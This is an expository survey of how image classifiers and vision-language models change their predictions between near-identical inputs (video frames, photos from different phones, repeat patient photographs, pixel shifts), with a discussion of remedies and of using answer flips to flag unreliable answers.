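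To train the added network, the researchers minimise the error on each frame plus λ times the change between consecutive outputs. Their analysis shows that if λ is below ½, a perfectly accurate model gains nothing by smoothing over real changes. Moving one output away from the correct value by a small amount adds that amount to the error, and can bring the output closer to at most two neighbours, which saves at most 2λ times the amount. If λ is larger than the number of frames in the training clip minus one, the lowest loss comes from repeating the first output on every frame. They confirmed this with λ = 8 and eight-frame clips, where the output became practically constant.

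Worst-frame training had no such safeguard, and a similar limit might help when training classifiers for steadiness. But the proof covers only losses that behave like ordinary distances, which many common losses do not, and the experiments cover enhancement, noise removal, depth and pixel-by-pixel labels. The method's effect on an image classifier's accuracy drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust has not yet been measured.

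## Near-duplicate photographs of the same scene

An app that identifies an object from a single photograph cannot average its predictions over frames, and it may give a different answer for a second photograph taken a moment later or with another phone. Still photographs also allow experiments that video does not, because the object can stay fixed while only the camera or the time of the shot changes.

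Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) begin *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* with two photos of a water bottle, taken about a second apart on a Samsung Galaxy S10 that was fixed in place and not touched. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, labelled one photo "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Like the webcam recording of a motionless pen, this example shows that a model's label can change between near-identical images, but not how often that happens.

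### Five phones in front of one screen

The researchers mounted five phones (a Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains to measure the rate. The screen displayed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and apps on the phones photographed each one from five angles. The same MobileNetV2, trained on ImageNet, labelled all the photos. The researchers checked the labels by hand and accepted any that fitted, such as "wine bottle" or "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

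A displayed picture counts as unstable if the network is right on at least one phone's photo of it and clearly wrong on another's. A picture that the network gets wrong on every phone counts as stable, even if the wrong answers differ. Like pm-k accuracy, the instability score depends on the number of chances to fail, so five phones will show more instability than two.

Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on all five phones, but 14 to 17% of the pictures were unstable. Accuracy doesn't reflect this instability because one phone's extra errors on some pictures largely cancel the other's extra errors on different ones.

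Predictions also differed between photos taken with the same phone at different angles, though much less often than between photos from different phones. This doesn't show that viewpoint matters little in general, because the photos were of a flat screen, and moving the phone can't reveal the other side of a bottle shown on it.

For most unstable pictures, the network's confidence score was low both when it was right and when it was wrong, so many of these changes were probably near-ties. Cidon and colleagues also found a noticeable group of exceptions, in which the score was very high for one phone's photo but not for another's.

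### Compression, processing and hardware

Any two phones differ in many ways, so Cidon and colleagues tested some of the differences separately. In the first three tests below, they started with raw photos, which a phone saves before most of its usual processing, and converted each one in several ways on a computer.

| What differed | Versions compared | Accuracy | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 3 | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
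| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing (ImageMagick, Photoshop) | 2 | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not reported | 0.64% |

Image processing turns the sensor's data into a viewable picture, for example by correcting colours and removing noise. In a phone, a special chip does this. Full access to the chip wasn't available on any phone, so the test used two computer programs to stand in for two such chips. It produced the most instability, even though it compared only two versions.

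The difference in accuracy between the two versions reflects only about a third of the changes in individual results. If 14.11% of the photos were right in one version only, and the accuracies differ by 4.79 points, then about 9.5% were right only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop.

In the hardware test, five other phones ran the network on identical image files. Only the Huawei and the Xiaomi gave different results from the rest, and both decoded JPEG files slightly differently. With PNG files, all five phones agreed on every picture, so the processors caused no instability in this test.

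Cidon and colleagues conclude that most of the instability comes from how phones process images, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they took raw photos with the iPhone and the Samsung and converted both the same way, instability between the two phones fell by only 11.5% on average. They suspect that the phones had already partly processed the "raw" files. That is possible, but Photoshop and ImageMagick may also differ from each other more than two phones' chips do, and the lenses, the sensors and the phones' slightly different positions on the mount could explain much of the remaining instability.

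### Training on pairs from two phones

The same team tried to reduce the instability with stability training, which penalises a network for giving different outputs for a picture and its altered copy. In one version, they replaced the altered copy of each Samsung photo with the iPhone's photo of the same display.

After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos, 7.22% of the pictures were unstable between the two phones. Training on the pairs reduced this to 3.91%. Using ten iPhone photos per class reduced it almost as much, to 4.22%, which matters because no developer can photograph everything with every phone. Random changes to colour, brightness and compression reduced it to 4.52% without any iPhone photos.

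The 3.91% result with pairs came from penalising differences in the network's internal representation. Penalising differences in the label scores instead hardly helped (6.32%, against 6.62% for ordinary fine-tuning in that set-up).

Cidon and colleagues report a reduction in instability of about 75%, which fits a fall from roughly 15% before any fine-tuning to 3.91%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is 46%, so most of the improvement seems to come from simply training on photos of the right objects. If the 15% is the rate for all five phones, the 75% figure also overstates the method's benefit, because comparing only two phones gives fewer chances for predictions to differ. The test was also small. The published percentages are all close to multiples of 1/332, which suggests 332 test pictures, of which 24 were unstable after ordinary fine-tuning and 13 after training on pairs,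 so some of that difference could be chance.

A simpler remedy is to count the network as correct if the right label is among its top three predictions, which reduced instability by about 30%. This suits a search tool that can list several results, but not a program that has to act on one.

### Larger sets from screens and prints

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a screen on a much larger scale. To build the ImageNet-ES dataset, they displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 classes in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of them with one camera, with the ceiling lamps on or off. Most of these pictures aren't near-duplicates, because they varied the exposure so widely that the object is sometimes unrecognisable.

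For ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues also took five shots of each photograph under each light with the camera on automatic. This produced 4,000 groups of five pictures, with nothing changed between shots. They took five so that they could average the accuracy over them. Checking whether a model gives all five the same label would test its consistency without requiring any new photographs.

A follow-up dataset from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) uses prints instead of a screen, because a screen's own light limits the effect of the room's lighting. It has six lighting conditions and, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), again five automatic shots of each scene.

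The absolute numbers from such sets may depend on how the photos were taken. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the follow-up's images and photographed the prints. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 model configurations was 54% for small prints that filled little of the frame and 88% for larger prints with the camera zoomed in. On the original dataset's photos of the same 20 images, it was 28%. If print size and zoom can change accuracy this much, they probably change instability as well, since a network's top class tends to have a smaller lead over the runner-up on harder pictures. The 14 to 17% instability from the five phones may therefore be quite different for real bottles on a real table.

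### Repeat photographs of patients

Doctors and nurses often photograph the same part of the body several times in one visit. These pictures show the body itself rather than a screen, and the disease can't change in the minute between them.

*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (Parham, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) tests a classifier that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate and precancer or cancer. Nurses at clinics in Lusaka took three pictures of each woman with a Samsung smartphone, in addition to the usual examination. The classifier's results did not affect anyone's treatment.

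At first the classifier did little better than chance, because it had been trained on photos from other kinds of camera. The researchers retrained it with photos of 120 women from the same programme and compared its results on the first two photos of each of 920 other women. It gave both photos the same class for 79% of these women. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.72. For 23 women (2.5%), it classified one photo as normal and the other as precancer or cancer.

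Parham and colleagues describe this as good reproducibility, and complete reversals were rare. But the result looks worse for the women who matter most to a screening programme. The classifier put 245 women in the most serious class on at least one of their two photos, and 75 of them (31%) got a milder class on the other. If a programme based treatment on a single photo, the decision for these 75 women would have depended on which photo it used.

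*The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* attributes changes in a model's output between near-identical photographs to slight movements of the body or camera, especially when the picture is ambiguous. It recommends that developers measure and report these changes.

Some near-duplicate photographs get confident but opposite scores from a model. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, show two photos of one precancerous cervix taken on the same day. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer), their classifier scored one photo 0.01 and the other 0.98. They had 3,509 cervical photographs of 1,760 patients, mostly two per session, and set aside a quarter for testing. An ordinary two-class classifier put photos of the same patient in different classes for 23% of the test patients.

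To reduce the disagreement, Lemay and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and averaged the scores from 50 such runs, although about 20 would have been enough. The disagreement fell from 23% to 13%, while accuracy hardly changed (73% and 75%, each with an uncertainty of three points). These two classifiers are a real counterpart to the imaginary A and B, which were equally accurate but differed greatly in steadiness. Lemay and colleagues trained each model only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also report gains for knees, breasts and eyes, but those tests used a mirrored copy of the same X-ray or clearly different views rather than near-duplicates.

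In skin photographs, larger differences between pictures go with more disagreement between a classifier's answers. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) tested a melanoma classifier that had matched dermatologists in accuracy. For 24 of the 79 lesions with several photos from one visit (30%), the classifier judged some photos to be melanoma and others not. When software rotated, mirrored, brightened or changed the contrast of pictures from the same collection, the classifier gave inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions (16%). The separate photos could also differ in angle and magnification, so some pairs would have failed the review that the video frames went through.

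### How consistent are human readers?

When a model classifies two near-identical photographs differently, a doctor may do so too. Researchers could test this by showing doctors both photographs of each pair, weeks apart and mixed with others so that nobody remembers the first. If doctors also reversed their judgment for 2.5% of the women in Lusaka, the classifier's 2.5% reversal rate would reflect the photographs more than the classifier. None of the three medical studies appears to include such a test.

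Studies of human readers usually show them the same picture twice. In *Dermatological changes in a prospective cohort of acutely ill, hospitalised Malawian children*, three dermatologists graded pictures of skin twice, and each agreed with their own first grades at kappas between 0.47 and 0.58. *Actinic keratosis metrics*, a review of sun-damaged skin, found that doctors generally agree with themselves more than with one another, but not perfectly.

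An ordinary classifier would be more consistent than any of the doctors on this test, because it always gives the same file the same answer. The doctors' results are still useful as a lower bound on how often people's answers would change between near-duplicates, because people who give different answers about one picture are unlikely to be more consistent about two slightly different ones.

People, like models, can be consistent without being accurate. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, two ophthalmologists saw 10 eye photographs twice, and each gave every photograph the same grade both times. But one graded 26 of the study's 30 photographs as healthy and the other graded 29 as healthy, although 18 were labeled as showing serious disease.

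### What each kind of pair can isolate

| Pair | Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring video frames | Camera | Position, pose, blur, background, light, compression |
| Two photos from an untouched phone | Object, framing, camera | Sensor noise, automatic settings |
| Photos from two phones | Object, light | Lens, sensor, processing, file format, slight viewpoint |
| One raw photo converted twice | Everything up to the saved file | Processing or compression |
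| Repeat photographs of a patient | Patient, usually the camera | Framing, angle, focus, light |

The most precise comparison changes only how a raw file is converted, but it is also the least natural, because software on a computer creates the difference after the photograph is taken. The compression and processing tests are therefore synthetic by the definition used here, even though they imitate what phones do to every picture.

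One phone may take consistently worse pictures than another, whereas neighbouring video frames, as Gu and colleagues point out, are equally hard to classify. A comparison of two phones should therefore report the accuracy on each phone's pictures as well as the instability.

Repeat photographs of patients are closest to how people will use these models, but they mix several causes of change in the model's output. One way to separate these causes is to have a robot take the images. In *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system*, a model's cancer score for one benign lesion varied less when a robot moved the ultrasound probe than when experts or non-experts did. The model classified the lesion correctly in every case, so the variation in score never changed the classification.

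### Photo-sharing sites as a source

In 2021, Shankar and colleagues proposed photo-sharing sites as another source, since people post pictures of the same scene taken at different moments, from different viewpoints and with different cameras. No one appears to have built a test set for classifiers from such pictures.

Some researchers have found near-duplicate photographs and removed them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set made from Flickr photographs. Events such as the 2012 Olympics had produced many similar pictures of the same scene, and the researchers deleted the near-duplicates, noting that the makers of ImageNet had done so too. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports 5,068 pairs of duplicate photos of celebrities, which were used to check whether people had labelled both copies alike. The researchers reviewed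 the candidate pairs by hand and discarded those taken at slightly different times or from different angles, which are the pairs needed to test whether a classifier's predictions stay the same.

Finding candidate pairs at scale is no longer difficult. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) found that about 64% of more than 8 billion images from Pinterest had a near-duplicate in the collection. Many of these are probably resized or edited copies of one picture, which a test set would have to exclude. People would still need to check the remaining pairs for similarity and correct labels. The pairs would also over-represent good photographs, because people tend to post the shots that came out well.

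## Vision-language models shown nearly the same image twice

A vision-language model can answer questions about a photograph, such as how many bottles are on a table or what a label says. To test whether its answers are consistent, researchers ask it the same question about two nearly identical images and compare the answers. They mostly use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because two free-form answers can be worded differently and still mean the same thing.

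### Shifts of up to 16 pixels

Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted each image sideways with wrap-around, in steps of four pixels up to 16 pixels in either direction, and repeated the question after each of the eight shifts. Wani and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, on about 14,000 images from SEED-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The other models in the table were tested on questions from *NaturalBench*. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were tested on only its first 560 images.

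| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% |

For every model in the table, an image whose answer changed at least once had a changed answer at about three of the eight shifts on average, so the flips cluster on a minority of images, as they did for classifiers. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B fell by only 0.3 points under the shifts.

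Both papers also give totals over all their edits, including 30-degree rotations and text pasted across the picture. People notice these edits at once, so the totals are weak evidence about near-identical images. For GPT-4o, the total is 93% of images, but pasted text alone affected 92%.

The low figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B may come from its input size. The model shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes about five pixels.

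All of these images are edited, and the wrap-around shift can change what a picture seems to show. If a person stands at the edge, the shift can cut off an arm and put it on the opposite side, so counting two people would be an understandable mistake. Counting questions were among the least stable. On SEED-Bench, shifts changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer at least once for 31% of the counting questions and 14% of the questions about the scene as a whole. But questions about text in the picture were just as unstable as counting questions, and small details probably matter more for both than for questions about the whole scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues also added or removed a border of up to 16 pixels, which leaves no misplaced strip, and this affected almost as many images (18% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash).

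The models are also dated. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced both it and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures show that vision-language models have the same problem as classifiers, but they don't measure how common it is in the best models of late 2026.

### Near-ties and model size

Some of these flips probably happen when the model is nearly tied between two answers. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, a model's confidence in its answer correlated strongly (0.76) with whether the answer stayed the same after the edits. Wani and colleagues also found that shifts changed Qwen3-VL-2B's internal representation, measured where the model produces its answer, by an average of only about 4% of the distance between two unrelated images.

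Near-ties don't explain every flip, though. In the butterfly example, the probability of "yes" swings widely from one shift to the next instead of hovering around 50%. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that edits that changed an answer disturbed the model's internal activity more at every layer than edits of the same image that didn't.

Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but no steadier. They tested Qwen3-VL at four sizes and two other model families at two sizes each. But the flip rates in their summary cover either pasted text alone or pasted text combined with the other edits. Larger models were often more easily misled by pasted text, which could hide an improvement on small shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shifts affected 17% of images for the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models and 24% for the smaller. Increasing model size clearly doesn't solve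 the problem by itself, but the evidence that it doesn't help with near-identical images is weak.

### Real frames from slightly different moments

*Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer match to neighbouring video frames. A model that answers questions about a video usually receives a few frames, for example eight, taken at regular intervals. Benchmarks specify the number of frames but not where the first one falls. Zhu and colleagues kept the number at eight and moved only the starting point, by a third or two-thirds of the interval. All the frames came unedited from the same video.

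The order of the answer options can also change a model's choice, so each model was asked every question with ten different orders, and its most common answer was used. Between two starting points, this answer changed on 18.7% of questions for Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while accuracy changed by less than two points. For two InternVL models, the answer changed on 15 to 16% of questions.

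Part of this is noise, because graphics processors don't always add numbers up in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues reran identical frames and questions, 2.3% of the answers changed for Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned random sampling off but don't report this rate for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, so some of the 7 to 8% of shifts that changed an answer may also be noise.

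Many of the answers also varied with the order of the options, even when the frames stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues split the ten option orders into two groups of five, with the same frames in both, and the groups' most common answers disagreed on about 19% of questions. Using a different starting point for one group raised this by 6 to 9 percentage points. Some answers were consistent across option orders but still changed with the starting point. In one example, the model picked the same option under all ten orders at one starting point and a different option under all ten at another.

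The main difficulty is the time between the frames. With eight frames and three starting points, neighbouring starting points are 1/24 of the video's length apart. That gap is no longer than the third of a second used in the classifier tests only if the video lasts eight seconds or less. In a three-minute video it is 7.5 seconds, long enough for a person to put down a knife and pick up a cup. The model then has different evidence, so a new answer may be reasonable. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 11.2% on MVBench, which consists of short clips, and 29.5% on Video-MME, which includes long ones, as one would expect if longer gaps matter. The MVBench figure is the better estimate for similar frames. It is still three times the noise rate, but it is based on 199 questions and nobody checked whether the frames looked alike.

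Video models may also be unstable for a reason that doesn't apply to image models. They typically label each frame with a code for its time, and according to *PAS* (2025), the usual code gives adjacent frames unequal weight even if their content is the same. A small change in timing can then make a model attend to different frames. To fix this, *PAS* applies several slightly offset codes inside the model and combines the results, which evens out the weights without retraining.

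Zhu and colleagues left the model unchanged and averaged its option probabilities over three sets of eight frames, each with a different starting point. To test this on Qwen3-VL-8B, they shifted all the frames by half an interval and counted how many answers changed. With a single set of eight frames, 18.2% changed. Averaging over three sets reduced this to 10.1%, while giving the model the same 24 frames at once reduced it only to 13.3%. The averaged answers were about as accurate as those from a single run on 32 frames, but took three times as long as a run on eight.

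### A windmill near and far

Other studies change the photograph so much that a different answer is less surprising. In *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 19,452 multiple-choice questions about plants, animals and landmarks. They paired each question with closer and more distant photographs of its subject. Qwen3.5-4B placed a windmill in Canada, then in Norway when shown a more distant view. LLaVA-1.5-13B assigned a plant to the mint family, but changed its answer to the daisy family after a close-up.

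The researchers kept only facts that models from four families could recall from text alone, so ignorance of the fact is an unlikely explanation. But a close-up can hide the shape of a plant, and a distant view can hide the details that distinguish one windmill from another. The reviewers of the video test sets would have rejected such pairs, since a distinctive feature is visible in only one picture. The windmill example shows that a model may fail to recognise the same thing from another distance, which is a different weakness from changing its answer when two pictures look nearly the same.

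Shi and colleagues' main measure is how well the lead of a model's first answer holds up. If *D* is the average share of that lead which the most threatening rival option gains, estimated from changes inside the model, the score is

1 / (1 + *D*).

A loss of 10% gives 0.91, and no loss gives 1. When the photograph changed, the scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Among the InternVL3.5 models, the score rose with each increase in size, which is further evidence that size can help. For all 15 models, reordering the answer options reduced the lead more than changing the photograph did, so some of their unsteadiness has nothing to do with vision. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell to 0.41 when the options were reordered.

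### Changes that models miss

A model can also be too steady. Many vision-language models fail to detect when two frames differ in a way that matters.

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, introduced a test called TimeCatch. A model sees a sequence of four to eight frames, such as a dive from the board to the water, and has to say whether two consecutive frames have been swapped. Half of the sequences contain a swap, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Across five open models and four datasets, the highest accuracy was 57.4%. People got between 75% and 92% right on a sample of the same sequences.

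The models could see the frames well enough to notice when random noise replaced one, which the best of them did more than 90% of the time on every dataset. When told that a swap had occurred and asked where, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to name the second position wherever the swap was. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL, especially the one with 32 billion parameters, were better at detecting swaps but still much worse at it than at detecting noise.

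In the three datasets made from video, the frames were originally 1 or 1.5 seconds apart, and the researchers removed frames that hardly differed from their neighbours, so these frames are not near-duplicates. People also had an advantage, because they could step through the sequence with the arrow keys and watch the motion jump backwards. But the models' accuracy rose only slightly when the swapped frames looked more different, so the size of the visible change was not the models' main problem.

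Reversing a whole video gives similar results. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) includes 1,350 questions whose correct option changes when the video is reversed, as when an opening door becomes a closing one. Four open models gave the same answer to both versions on 42 to 47% of the questions, and they were right about both on only 21 to 32%. *INFACT* (2026) shuffled or reversed frames where order matters. On one part of the test, several open models never changed a correct answer, which gave them a sensitivity score of 0, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.34 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72.

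*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the smallest change, such as altered contrast, that a model can detect when it compares two pictures. GPT-4o and the InternVL2.5 models missed changes that people easily see. So GPT-4o can both change its answer after a shift of a few pixels and overlook a distortion that is obvious to a person.

Training a model to give identical answers for similar frames may make it steadier, but it could also teach the model to ignore a meaningful change, such as a door starting to close. A fair test needs some pairs of images with the same correct answer and some with different ones, like those in *NaturalBench*.

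### Flips as a warning sign

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can use changes in a model's answers to tell which ones to distrust. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on *NaturalBench* and found that 79% of all its answers were correct. Among answers that stayed the same through all 27 edits, including rotations and pasted text, 88% were correct. These stable answers made up 71% of the total, so only about 56% of the others can have been correct, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.

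One model's flips can also help predict whether another model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which images several small open models answered consistently, and used this to train a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At a setting where 92% of the answers it accepted were correct, the classifier accepted 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% when Gemini's own confidence scores were used in the same way. Gemini was already right 82% of the time, so the gain in reliability is moderate, and it requires running the small models many times on each image.

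Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models*, apply this idea to video. They never change an answer. They only rank the answers from most to least trustworthy, so that people can check the doubtful ones. Each of three open models answers the question four times:

- from 16 evenly spaced frames;
- from eight frames taken at slightly shifted moments;
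- from 24 frames;
- from eight frames in reverse order.

A small statistical model then estimates from the 12 responses how likely the original answer is to be correct. Ren and Chandra test this estimate on a labelled sample before using it on a new kind of video. If it isn't reliably better than the vision-language model's ordinary confidence score, they keep that score instead.

They measure the quality of a ranking by the average error rate as one accepts more and more answers:

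AURC = (1/*N*) ∑ⱼ (errors among the first *j* answers) / *j*,

where *j* runs from 1 to *N*. (The letters stand for "area under the risk-coverage curve".) Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If it comes last in the ranking, the AURC is about 0.06, and if it comes first, it is about 0.52, although accuracy is 75% both times.

The framework reduced the AURC by 16.6% on HERBench, a set of questions about long videos, and by 18.9% on Perception Test, which uses shorter videos. If people checked only the less trusted half of the answers, the error rate in the other half would fall from 37.3% to 30.8% on HERBench and from 14.8% to 8.3% on Perception Test.

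Resampling the frames contributed surprisingly little to this. Using all three models' answers to only the 16-frame version gave reductions of 14.1% and 18.3%, while using one model's answers to all four versions gave less than 2%. This is probably because a model's flips add little to what its confidence already shows, whereas a different model has different weaknesses. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' data, too, steadiness on an image correlated only weakly between models (0.11 to 0.35).

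Ren and Chandra also rebuilt the measurements of PhaseGuard+, which by their description resamples just one model at several starting points, and used them to rank Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on Perception Test. The AURC fell by 18.1%, compared with 18.7% with their own measurements. Resampling a single model may therefore be more useful than the first result suggests, at least for some models or with better-chosen starting points.

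### Answers that are steady and wrong

An answer can stay the same after every edit and still be wrong, as 12% of such answers were in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test. Because most answers were stable, these wrong answers made up about 40% of all errors, and checking only for changed answers would have missed all of them.

Such errors are most likely where a model relies on what usually happens instead of what the picture shows. Ren and Chandra built 178 two-option questions about videos that contradict common expectations. All three models chose the same answer on 65% of these questions, and 85% of those shared answers were wrong. On comparable questions where the evidence was clearly visible and didn't contradict expectations, 31% of the shared answers were wrong. The models' accuracy on the misleading videos was between 16% and 38%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Their average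 confidence in wrong answers was between 73% and 92%.

Doubling the number of frames from eight to sixteen changed accuracy by at most about one point. Individual answers may still have changed, since flips in opposite directions can cancel. But accuracy so far below chance means that the models consistently favored the wrong option rather than wavering between the two, and a ranking based on agreement would have rated many of these errors as trustworthy.
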